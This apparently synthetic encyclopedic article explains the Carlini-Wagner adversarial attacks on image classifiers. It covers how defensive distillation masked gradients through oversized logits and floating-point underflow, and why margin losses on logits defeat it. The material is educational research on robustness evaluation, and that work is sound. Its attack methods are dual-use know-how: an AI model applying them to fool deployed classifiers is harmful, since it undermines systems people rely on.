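# Carlini-Wagner attacks on neural networks and the defeat of defensive distillation

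## Adversarial examples and the attacks known before 2016

The Carlini-Wagner attacks are three algorithms that search for the smallest change to an image that will make a neural network misclassify it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced them to measure how small a change can fool a network, and used them to break a defence called defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) had proposed that defence and reported that it cut an earlier attack's success rate from about 96% to under 0.5%.

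An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term after finding that they could create such inputs for every network they studied, often with changes too faint to notice. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On one small network for handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of 0.3 per pixel caused errors on only 5% of them. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified some of the altered images, a property called transfer.

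Most experiments in this field use three public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, also in ten classes. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Classifiers, logits and the softmax

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image x and computes a raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, Z(x), with Zᵢ(x) for the score of class i. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities F(x) that sum to one:

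Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x)/T)

The number T is the temperature, normally 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, raised it to get softer probabilities, because a second network could learn more from these than from labels alone. Suppose a network with three classes computes logits of 5, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. At T = 10 they are about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, and as T grows further they all approach one third. The order of the classes never changes, so the label C(x), the class with the highest probability, is the same at every temperature.

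The cross-entropy loss for class i is J(x, i) = −log Fᵢ(x), where Fᵢ(x) is the probability that the network assigns to that class. In the example at T = 1, the loss is about 0.05 for the first class and 5.05 for the third. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss for the correct labels. An attacker can use the same method with the weights fixed, computing how the loss changes with each pixel and then adjusting the pixels.

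This requires knowledge of the network. Carlini and Wagner assume a white-box attack throughout, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and the weights. They consider this assumption realistic as well as cautious, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack that, and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the original.

An attack can also be targeted, meaning that it aims for a chosen wrong class t, or untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success. Running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input gives an untargeted attack, but usually takes more computation. Some targets are much harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

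### The size of a change

"Slightly" needs a measure. The literature mostly uses three, all computed on pixel values scaled to the range [0, 1]. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. For a greyscale MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, they work out as follows:

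| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels change, by 0.3 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The last two rows show how much the measured size of a change depends on the choice of distance. One white speck is tiny in L0 but as large as possible in L∞, while a faint haze over the whole picture is tiny in L∞ but as large as possible in L0. None of the three distances matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each without arguing for any of them.

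With a distance D in hand, the attacker's problem is:

minimise D(x, x′)
subject to C(x′) = t, and every pixel of x′ lies in [0, 1]

The second condition keeps x′ a valid image. The first makes the problem hard because the label stays constant over whole regions and then jumps, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow, and because the boundaries between regions have complicated shapes. Practical attacks therefore solve an easier problem. A minimum-distortion attack still searches for a small D, while a fixed-budget attack accepts any successful x′ within a set distance ε of the original image.

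### Attacks as upper bounds

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the robustness of a classifier at x as the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. To get a figure for the whole classifier, it divides this distance by the L2 norm of the image and averages the result over many images. The distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound on the robustness at x. If an attack finds one at distance 1.5, a better search might still find another at 0.5.

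A failed attack sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on a network's robustness, because there may be no adversarial example within range or the search may have missed one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives several possible reasons for a miss, including a badly conditioned optimisation, an attack that is too weak, and gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain close by. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), an attack's strength also depends on the defence under test, since different defences obstruct different attacks. An attack that works well against ordinary networks may therefore fail against a new defence.

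A lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example requires a proof that no input within that distance changes the label. Deciding this exactly is NP-complete for common kinds of network, and in 2017 exact methods could handle only a few hundred units. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used one of these methods to measure how far the distances found by an attack exceed the true minimum. They trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, ran a Carlini-Wagner attack on ten images with nine target labels each, and then used a verifier called Reluplex to search for the true minimum. For L∞ distance, Reluplex finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the average true minimum was 0.038. The attack's distance exceeded the minimum by an average of about 12% per case.

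That is a good result for the attack, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Gradient descent had run into a local minimum, and restarting it after a random step did not help much. The network was very small and undefended, and the gap may not be similar on a large one.

Proof methods have improved since, but attacks are still needed. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, still describe networks trained on adversarial examples as generally difficult to certify. The measured robustness of such networks mostly reflects how well they withstand the best attack tried so far.

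### The earlier attacks

Szegedy and colleagues set out to find the closest adversarial example they could. They turned the condition on the label into a penalty:

minimise c·‖x′ − x‖² + J(x′, t), with every pixel of x′ in [0, 1]

Here ‖·‖ is the L2 norm and c is the weight on distance. Too large a c leaves the image almost unchanged and its label the same, while too small a c lets the attack succeed but with more distortion than necessary. For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that keeps the pixels in range. Each step follows the gradient of the whole expression, rescaled by a running estimate of the curvature. They then searched over c for the successful adversarial image closest to the original. They noted that this would solve the problem exactly if the loss were convex, which it generally is not for neural networks. The method is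 also slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it at over four seconds for one MNIST image. Carlini and Wagner later kept the penalty form but replaced the cross-entropy with a margin between logits.

The fast gradient sign method came out of a theory about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear model with weights w, shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 3.9, although no pixel has moved by more than 0.1. The attack treats the network's loss as linear around x and takes the same kind of step, away from the true class y:

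x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

A targeted version subtracts ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)) instead. The attack needs only one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues designed it to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to use continually during training, which L-BFGS could not do. They did not design it to find the smallest change, and it moves essentially every pixel by the full ε even when less would do. It also uses only the gradient at x. The resulting step is the most damaging one within the ε limit for logistic regression, but not necessarily for a deep network. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get every image misclassified even with a very large ε.

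The obvious repair is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this, starting from x′₀ = x:

x′ₖ₊₁ = clip(x′ₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₖ, y)))

The clip operation keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio set the step size α to one grey level out of 255 and took 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels. They also ran a targeted form, which subtracts the step and aims at the class that the network considers least likely for the clean image. They wanted more striking errors than an untargeted attack may produce on ImageNet, where the network might only mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They were testing whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed, so they needed a perturbation small enough not to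 spoil the picture, but not the smallest possible one. Later papers often call this type of attack projected gradient descent.

DeepFool returns to minimum distortion, for untargeted attacks under L2. Its purpose is measurement. For a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, the nearest point on the boundary has a closed formula: add r = −f(x)·w/‖w‖². If f(x) = 2 and w = (3, 4), then r = (−0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4. With more classes, the algorithm replaces the network by its linear approximation at the current point and computes, for each other class k, the score gap gₖ between k and the original class and the gradient wₖ of that gap. It picks the class with the smallest |gₖ|/‖wₖ‖, the nearest boundary, and steps onto it:

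x′ ← x′ + |gₖ|·wₖ/‖wₖ‖²

It repeats this until the label changes, and finally stretches the total change by 2% to make sure of crossing the boundary. The procedure is greedy, with no guarantee of reaching the true minimum, but its ceilings were much lower than those of the fast method. On one MNIST network the average change was 20% of the image's own L2 norm with DeepFool and 100% with fast gradient sign. Someone who had only the fast method would have credited the same network with five times the robustness. (The comparison is a little unkind to fast gradient sign, which controls L∞.)

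The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, changes as few pixels as it can. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had in mind inputs such as malware files, where an attacker cannot adjust every feature a little. The attack computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. For each pair of pixels p and q it adds up two quantities:

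α = the effect of raising p and q on the score of the target class
β = the effect of raising p and q on the scores of all other classes together

Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, the attack selects the one with the largest −α·β, sets both pixels to full intensity, removes them from the search and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target class or when it reaches its limit on changed pixels. It uses pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. For example, a pixel with effects of 5 on the target and 0.1 on the rest fails, as does one with effects of −0.5 and −6, but their combined effects of 4.5 and −5.9 meet both conditions. Even on an MNIST image, the first step requires a search over about 307,000 pairs.

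Papernot and colleagues used the derivatives of the logits in JSMA because they had found that the softmax produces extreme derivative values, which made the saliency maps less accurate. In 270,000 attempts on MNIST images, the attack reached its target 97% of the time, and a successful attempt changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Largely the same group then used JSMA to test defensive distillation.

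## How defensive distillation stopped the earlier attacks

Defensive distillation changes how a defender trains a classifier. The defender trains the same kind of network twice at a raised softmax temperature, then sets the temperature back to 1 before use. The network keeps its architecture and running speed, and no extra component inspects the inputs.

### The training procedure

Papernot and colleagues set out these steps:

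1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the images and their ordinary labels, with the softmax at a temperature T above 1. The experiments went up to T = 100.
2. Run the teacher over the training images, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities F(x) for each one. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the same images, again at temperature T, with the soft labels in place of the ordinary ones.
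4. Set the temperature to 1 and put the second network to use.

Step 3 minimises this loss, averaged over the training images:

−Σᵢ Fᵢ(x)·log Fᵢᵈ(x)

Here F is the teacher and Fᵈ is the distilled network. An ordinary label would make every term zero except the correct class's, whereas soft labels weight each class's term by the teacher's probability for that class.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean had used soft labels from a large network to train a small one and so save computation. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size because they wanted resistance to attack rather than compression. They reasoned that soft labels would make the second network less overconfident. For a badly written 7 that could pass for a 1, the ordinary label gives the 7 a probability of 100%. The first network might give 60% to the 7 and 40% to the 1, and training on those probabilities does not push the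 second network to fit the image so tightly. They expected the second network's output to vary more smoothly around its training images, which would make it harder to fool.

Papernot et al., who proposed defensive distillation, pointed out a difficulty in their own analysis. The soft-label loss is lowest when the distilled network reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, so perfect training would yield a copy of the teacher that is no harder to fool. They answered that real training uses a finite set of images and finds only approximate solutions, and that the distilled network did resist attacks better in their experiments.

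### The evidence of 2015 and 2016

The experiments used two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Distillation at T = 20 barely changed accuracy on clean images, which fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

For the attack, Papernot and colleagues used JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. They took 100 test images from each dataset and aimed each one at all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it needed to change more than 112 input features, since they thought that people or an anomaly detector would notice a larger change. That limit is 14% of the pixels in an MNIST image but under 4% of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The success rates were:

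| Distillation temperature | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

Temperatures of 20 and above nearly stopped the attack on MNIST. The differences among the last five MNIST rates mean little, because 0.45% is four successes out of 900 and 1.45% is thirteen. On CIFAR-10 the success rate fell more slowly, and about one attempt in twenty still succeeded at T = 100.

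Soft labels alone gave little protection. Distilling at T = 1 barely helped on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the attack did slightly better than against an undefended network. Papernot and colleagues also tried labels softened by a fixed amount, with 0.9 for the correct class, and JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time on MNIST. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) trained a single network at a high temperature, without a teacher, and then set T back to 1. They found it about as accurate and resistant as a fully distilled network on both datasets. If that is right, the protection came from training at one temperature and deploying at another, and distillation was unnecessary.

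Papernot et al. (2015) tested only one attack and warned that others, such as L-BFGS, might still succeed. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested the fast gradient sign method as well, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. With ε = 0.3, it succeeded 88.03% of the time against the undistilled MNIST network, but less than 1.5% of the time, over all 10,000 test images, against a network distilled at T = 100. The two attacks change images in very different ways, so this second result made the defence look fairly general.

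Papernot and colleagues also estimated robustness as the average share of features that JSMA had to change. With distillation, this average rose from 1.55% to 14.08% on MNIST and from 0.39% to 2.57% on CIFAR-10. But 14.08% of MNIST's 784 pixels is about 110, almost the 112 that JSMA was allowed to change. Nearly every attempt failed, so the MNIST average mostly reflects that limit and gives no information about the distance to the closest adversarial examples.

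"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" ends with a measurement that seemed to explain all its others. For each CIFAR-10 test image, it reports the average size of the gradients that an attacker would use. Without distillation, this average was above 0.001 for 4,763 of the 10,000 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8. With distillation at temperature T = 100, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. The paper describes this as a reduction by factors of up to 10³⁰ and concludes that distillation made the network smoother.

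### The argument from the Jacobian

The theoretical case for smoothness starts from the derivative of each probability with respect to each pixel. Together these derivatives form the network's Jacobian:

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Zₗ/∂xⱼ)

The temperature T appears twice in each entry of the Jacobian, as the factor 1/T in front and inside each probability, where it divides the logits. Papernot and colleagues concluded that raising T "for fixed values of the logits" shrinks every entry. The deployed network runs at T = 1, but they argued that resetting the temperature changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes, so the low sensitivity should remain in the weights. They offered this as an intuition and said it needed further formal analysis.

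Even with fixed logits, the conclusion holds only when T is large enough. Suppose the logits are 10, 6 and 2, and that one pixel raises the first logit by one unit per unit of brightness and doesn't affect the other two. The derivative of the first probability with respect to that pixel is F₁(1 − F₁)/T, which is 0.018 at T = 1, 0.058 at T = 2, 0.025 at T = 10 and 0.002 at T = 100. The derivative rises at first because the softmax is nearly flat when one logit is much larger than the others, and a moderate temperature moves it back towards the steep part of its curve.

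The assumption of fixed logits is the more serious problem. During training, the loss depends on Z/T. Dividing by T = 100 flattens the probabilities, and training lowers the loss by making the logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner checked this by summing the absolute values of an image's logits. The sum averaged 5.8 on an undistilled network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100, which is 83 times larger. Katzir and Elovici found logits roughly 15 times larger at T = 30, on a network with only two classes. In both cases the logits grew by somewhat less than a factor of T, but enough to undo most of the division.

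In the idealized case, the distilled network's logits are exactly T times those of an ordinary network. Dividing them by temperature T gives the same probabilities as the ordinary network produces at temperature 1. The derivatives of the logits are also T times larger, which cancels the factor 1/T and leaves the Jacobian the same size. When the defender then sets the temperature to 1, the softmax receives logits T times larger than the ordinary network's, but their order is unchanged. The two networks therefore assign the same label to every possible image and have the same adversarial examples at the same distances. A defender could get the same result by multiplying an ordinary network's logits by a constant such as 100.

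The second round of training gives a real distilled network different weights, so its logits are not an exact multiple of an ordinary network's, and it may be somewhat more or less robust as a result. But Papernot and colleagues relied on the fact that resetting T preserves the order of the classes, which also means that the reset cannot protect any image.

The confidence figures that Papernot and colleagues reported fit this account. They averaged the probability of the predicted class on CIFAR-10, counting every mistake as zero, and the average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. The T = 20 network classified 81.39% of the images correctly, so its average confidence in a correct answer was above 99%. They took the rise as a sign of a better model, but oversized logits would also produce it.

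### How the gradient becomes zero

The loss that most of the earlier attacks follow is the cross-entropy. Its derivative with respect to the logits has a simple form. For the loss J(x, c) of some class c:

∂J(x, c)/∂Zᵢ = Fᵢ(x) − 1 if i = c, and Fᵢ(x) otherwise

With logits of 10, 6 and 2, the softmax probabilities are about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. If the first class is the true one, the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits are about −0.018, 0.018 and 0.0003. Backpropagation multiplies these by the derivatives of the logits with respect to each pixel and adds the products to get the gradient at that pixel.

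Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 1,000, 600 and 200. The second probability becomes e⁻⁴⁰⁰, about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, and the third about 10⁻³⁴⁷. The smallest positive number the 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both probabilities to zero, which is called underflow. The first probability is computed as exactly 1, so its derivative is 1 − 1 = 0. All three derivatives are zero, so the gradient is zero at every pixel, however strongly the pixels affect the logits. Exact arithmetic would still give a tiny gradient in a useful direction.

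Papernot and colleagues ran their computations in 32 bits to speed them up on graphics processors. For 7,908 images, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is at or near the smallest magnitude that 32-bit numbers can represent.

The gradient disappears in stages. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, work out the limits for standard 32-bit code in terms of a margin m, the true class's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials. Once m passes about 16.6, adding e⁻ᵐ to 1 gives exactly 1, and the derivative for the true class rounds to zero. The derivatives for the other classes stay nonzero until m reaches about 88. Between those values, the gradient still shows which pixels raise the wrong classes' logits, but no longer shows which pixels lower the true class's logit.

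In the example, the margin is about 4 at T = 1. If the logits grow in proportion to T, the first of the derivatives underflows to zero at a temperature of about 4 and the rest at about 22. Most of the collapse in JSMA's success rate on MNIST happened between T = 2 and T = 20. The two ranges roughly match, but an example with three made-up logits cannot establish that underflow caused the collapse.

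Underflow would also explain why the success rates level off, because once most of the gradients are zero, a higher temperature cannot reduce them further. Papernot and colleagues instead suggested that the rates level off when the probabilities are already close to uniform. They reported that the highest probability on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40.

### Why each attack failed

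The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of 10⁻³⁰ gives the same full step of ε as a gradient of 1. If the gradient is exactly zero, however, the step is also zero and the attack returns the original image. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that the attack left most images unchanged on networks distilled at T = 50 for MNIST and notMNIST, a dataset of letters. On a third dataset, of house numbers, the attack still produced working examples. Iterating the attack does not help when the gradient is zero, because each new step starts from the same image and has the same zero gradient.

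In a targeted attack, the target class's probability is near zero, so the derivative of its loss with respect to its own logit is about −1, which rounding cannot turn into zero. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that distilled networks were about as vulnerable as other networks to the targeted form of the gradient sign attack. Katzir and Elovici found that the same attack also succeeded against their two-class network, and concluded that defensive distillation stops untargeted attacks but inherently cannot stop targeted ones.

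Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the gradient of the true class's cross-entropy vanishes. With only two classes, an input that leaves one enters the other, so the targeted and untargeted attacks had the same goal and differed only in the loss they used. The gradient would not necessarily vanish for an untargeted attack that used a different loss.

Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still resists the fast gradient sign attack when the attacker divides the logits by T before the softmax, even though this should restore the gradients. They say they cannot explain this result, and underflow does not explain it either.

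Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure of L-BFGS to zero gradients, which make the optimiser stop. However, this attack aims at a target class, whose cross-entropy should keep a gradient. Whether it does depends on how the program computes the loss. If it computes the softmax first, the target's probability may round to zero, and the logarithm of zero has no usable derivative. If it computes the logarithm directly from the logits, as Zₜ − log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ) with the usual safeguard against overflow, the gradient survives. The failure is therefore not necessarily evidence of a weakness in L-BFGS as an optimiser.

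Carlini and Wagner give the same reason for DeepFool's failure. DeepFool's step length is the gap between two class scores divided by the size of that gap's gradient. If the scores are probabilities, the gap is close to 1 and its gradient is zero, so the formula divides by zero. If the scores are logits, scaling them all by a factor T scales both the gap and its gradient by T. The factor cancels, so larger logits alone would not change any step.

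The original version of JSMA works on the logits, but Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with a version that works on the softmax outputs. Carlini and Wagner (2016) learned this from them directly, as they report in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The softmax version is exposed to underflow, which can leave one probability at 1 and the rest at 0. Every term in the Jacobian that could be non-zero contains a product of two different probabilities, so every term is then zero. The attack finds α = β = 0 for every pair of pixels, no pair meets its conditions, and it stops.

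Having a target class does not help this version of JSMA, because it uses the derivative of Fₜ itself, which contains the tiny factor. The cross-entropy uses the derivative of log Fₜ, which is the derivative of Fₜ divided by Fₜ, and the division cancels that factor. JSMA also makes the problem worse by ranking pairs of pixels by −α·β. The probabilities always sum to one, so β equals −α here and the score is α². If α is 10⁻³⁰, a 32-bit floating-point number can still hold it at full precision, but its square rounds to zero.

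The version of JSMA that uses logits avoids underflow, but Carlini and Wagner found that it also fails on distilled networks. They attribute this to JSMA giving equal weight to changes in every logit, including those of classes too unlikely to become the output. Suppose the true class has a logit of 10, the target 6 and a third class −100. Changing a certain pair of pixels would raise the target by 10 and the third class by 15 and leave the true class unchanged. The logits would become 10, 16 and −85, and the network would output the target class. But JSMA accepts only pairs with a negative β, the total change in the logits of all classes other than the target. Here β is +15, so JSMA rejects the pair even though changing it would have succeeded immediately.

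JSMA has this flaw on ordinary networks too, where the attack mostly works anyway. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies the flaw by making the logits larger, but larger logits alone cannot have that effect. If every logit grew by the same factor, α and β would grow by that factor too. Their signs and the ranking of the pixel pairs would stay the same, so JSMA would choose the same pixels. The logits of the distilled network must also differ in their proportions, presumably with relatively more movement in the irrelevant classes. Carlini and Wagner measured only the logits' overall size, so this part of the explanation remains incomplete.

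### Gradient masking

The vanished gradients of a distilled network are a case of gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term for defences that build a model without useful gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives an image the label of the most similar training image, so its output is constant over whole regions and an attacker has no gradient to follow.

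The same work tested networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 on MNIST. Fast gradient sign failed when the attacker computed the gradient on the distilled network. The attacker then trained an undistilled substitute on the distilled network's outputs and ran fast gradient sign on the substitute, which produced images that fooled the distilled network at every temperature. The distilled network still had adversarial examples, but its gradient did not lead the attacker to them. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that transfer can defeat any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's underlying mistakes.

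There are two accounts of how distillation masks the gradient. The black-box study hypothesized that it reduces gradients in small neighbourhoods around the training points, which would be real but very local smoothing. Katzir and Elovici argue instead that the gradient vanishes for any correctly classified input, whether or not it is near a training image. Measurements by Ross and Doshi-Velez favour the second account. For each network, they measured the gradients of the log-probabilities of the classes it did not predict. These gradients were larger in the distilled networks than in the others by many orders of magnitude. If the distilled networks were smooth around their inputs, the gradients should have been small.

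Very large logits can mask gradients even in a network trained without distillation. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network on which the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel. A 100-step gradient attack was ineffective until the evaluators divided the logits by a constant. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists underflow and rounding among the main reasons cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. Losses computed directly from the logits can avoid the problem.

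In 2015 Papernot and colleagues considered whether an attacker who knew about the defence could do better. They thought the existing attacks were close to optimal against any model, and that it was "not clear" how such an attacker could adapt. The growth of the logits suggests the obvious approach of dividing them by T or leaving out the softmax. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that the original defence masks gradients, writing that it "destroys gradients essential to the heuristics of attacks" instead of reducing the model's error. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout.

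## The margin loss and its smoothed forms

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty form of the L-BFGS attack and looked for a better penalty than cross-entropy. They wanted a function f of the altered image x′ with this property:

f(x′) ≤ 0 exactly when C(x′) = t

Unlike the label C(x′), f can change gradually with the pixels and so give an optimiser a slope to follow. The attack then solves:

minimise D(x, x′) + c·f(x′), with every pixel of x′ in [0, 1]

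The constant c now multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so a larger c gives more weight to reaching the target class. If f stops falling at zero, once the attack has succeeded, only the distance term is left to minimize, and this moves x′ back towards the original image until it is close to the decision boundary.

### Seven candidates

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f. The table lists them for a targeted attack, with max taken over all classes i other than t. Here (e)⁺ is e if e is positive and zero otherwise, and softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of (u)⁺. The last two columns apply to an example in which the true class has a logit of 10, the target 6 and a third class 2. The slope is the change in f per unit increase in the target's logit.

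| Loss | Formula | Value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | J(x′, t) − 1 | 3.02 | −0.98 |
| f2 | (max Fᵢ − Fₜ)⁺ | 0.96 | −0.035 |
| f3 | softplus(max Fᵢ − Fₜ) − log 2 | 0.59 | −0.026 |
| f4 | (0.5 − Fₜ)⁺ | 0.48 | −0.018 |
| f5 | −log(2Fₜ) | 3.33 | −0.98 |
| f6 | (max Zᵢ − Zₜ)⁺ | 4.00 | −1 |
| f7 | softplus(max Zᵢ − Zₜ) − log 2 | 3.33 | −0.98 |

The formulas for f1 and f5 in this table differ from the published ones, which appear to contain sign errors. The published f1 is 1 − J(x′, t), where J is the cross-entropy, and minimising it would make the target class less likely. The published f5 is −log(2Fₜ − 2), but Fₜ is at most 1, so the argument of the logarithm is never positive. The first version of the paper stated all seven losses for untargeted attacks, with the true class y in place of t. In that version, f1 was 1 − J(x′, y) and f5 was −log(2 − 2F_y), and both make sense. Carlini and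 Wagner probably introduced the errors when they rewrote the formulas for a target class. The code Carlini (2016) released as *l2_attack.py* does not help confirm this, because it contains only the margin loss.

Ignoring ties, only f2, f3, f6 and f7 meet the stated requirement exactly. Both f4 and f5 reach zero when the target's probability reaches 0.5. That guarantees success, but an attack can succeed with less, for instance when the target has a probability of 0.4 and two other classes have 0.3 each. As corrected here, f1 reaches zero at a probability of about 0.37, when another class could still have 0.6. Carlini and Wagner say that they added the constants only to fit the definition and that these do not affect the result. Adding a constant does not change the gradient, but it does change which inputs satisfy f(x′) ≤ 0 and so count as successes.

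In the table, the slopes of f2, f3 and f4 have magnitudes between 0.018 and 0.035, while the other four have magnitudes close to 1. If the true class's logit rose from 10 to 20, the target's probability would fall to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ and the slopes of f2, f3 and f4 would shrink with it, while those of f1, f5, f6 and f7 would stay close to −1.

### The comparison on MNIST

The experiment used 1,000 MNIST instances. For each loss, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of binary search over c, with 10,000 iterations of Adam, a gradient-descent method that adapts its step sizes, at each step. The figures below are average L2 distortions, with success rates in brackets, for attacks that used a change of variables to keep pixels in range.

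| Loss | Easiest target | Average case | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

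In the average case, f2, f3 and f4 failed on about half the instances. Their average distortions cover only successful attempts, so they can look reasonable despite the failures, and f2's is even lower than f6's. f2's distortion also seems to fall as the targets get harder because fewer attempts succeed, and those that do are presumably the ones that needed little change.

Among the four losses that always succeeded, f6 had the lowest distortion in this comparison. In the average case, f7 was within 2% of it and f5 within about 3%. The distortion for f1 was 25% higher than for f6. Carlini and Wagner describe a factor of three between the best and worst losses, which is much more than the gap among these four. The losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

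With projected gradient descent, which clips the pixels into range after each step, f5 needed a distortion of 3.47 in the average case and f6 needed 3.41. On the easiest targets, f5 was slightly better, at 1.94 against 1.95. The evidence for choosing the hard margin, f6, over f5 is therefore weak on ordinary networks, but the evidence against f2, f3 and f4 is very strong.

### Why no single c works for the probabilities

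Carlini and Wagner explain the failures in terms of c. Suppose the attack takes a small step of length s away from the original image. The distance term rises by s, and c·f falls by at most c·s·|∇f|, where |∇f| is the length of the gradient of f. The step lowers the total only if c is larger than 1/|∇f|.

Carlini and Wagner then measured how the gradient changes along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 over the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, very flat at the start and steep near the boundary. On average, the gradient of the probability-based loss was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

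With a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, c has to exceed about a million before the attack will move at all, while a c of 2 would be enough near the boundary. If the attack uses the larger c, it gives distance almost no weight near the boundary and takes whatever direction lowers f fastest, however much that changes the image. Consistent with this, when Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average value chosen for f4 was 10⁶. A margin between logits has a fairly steady slope along the same path, so one value of c can balance distance against f throughout.

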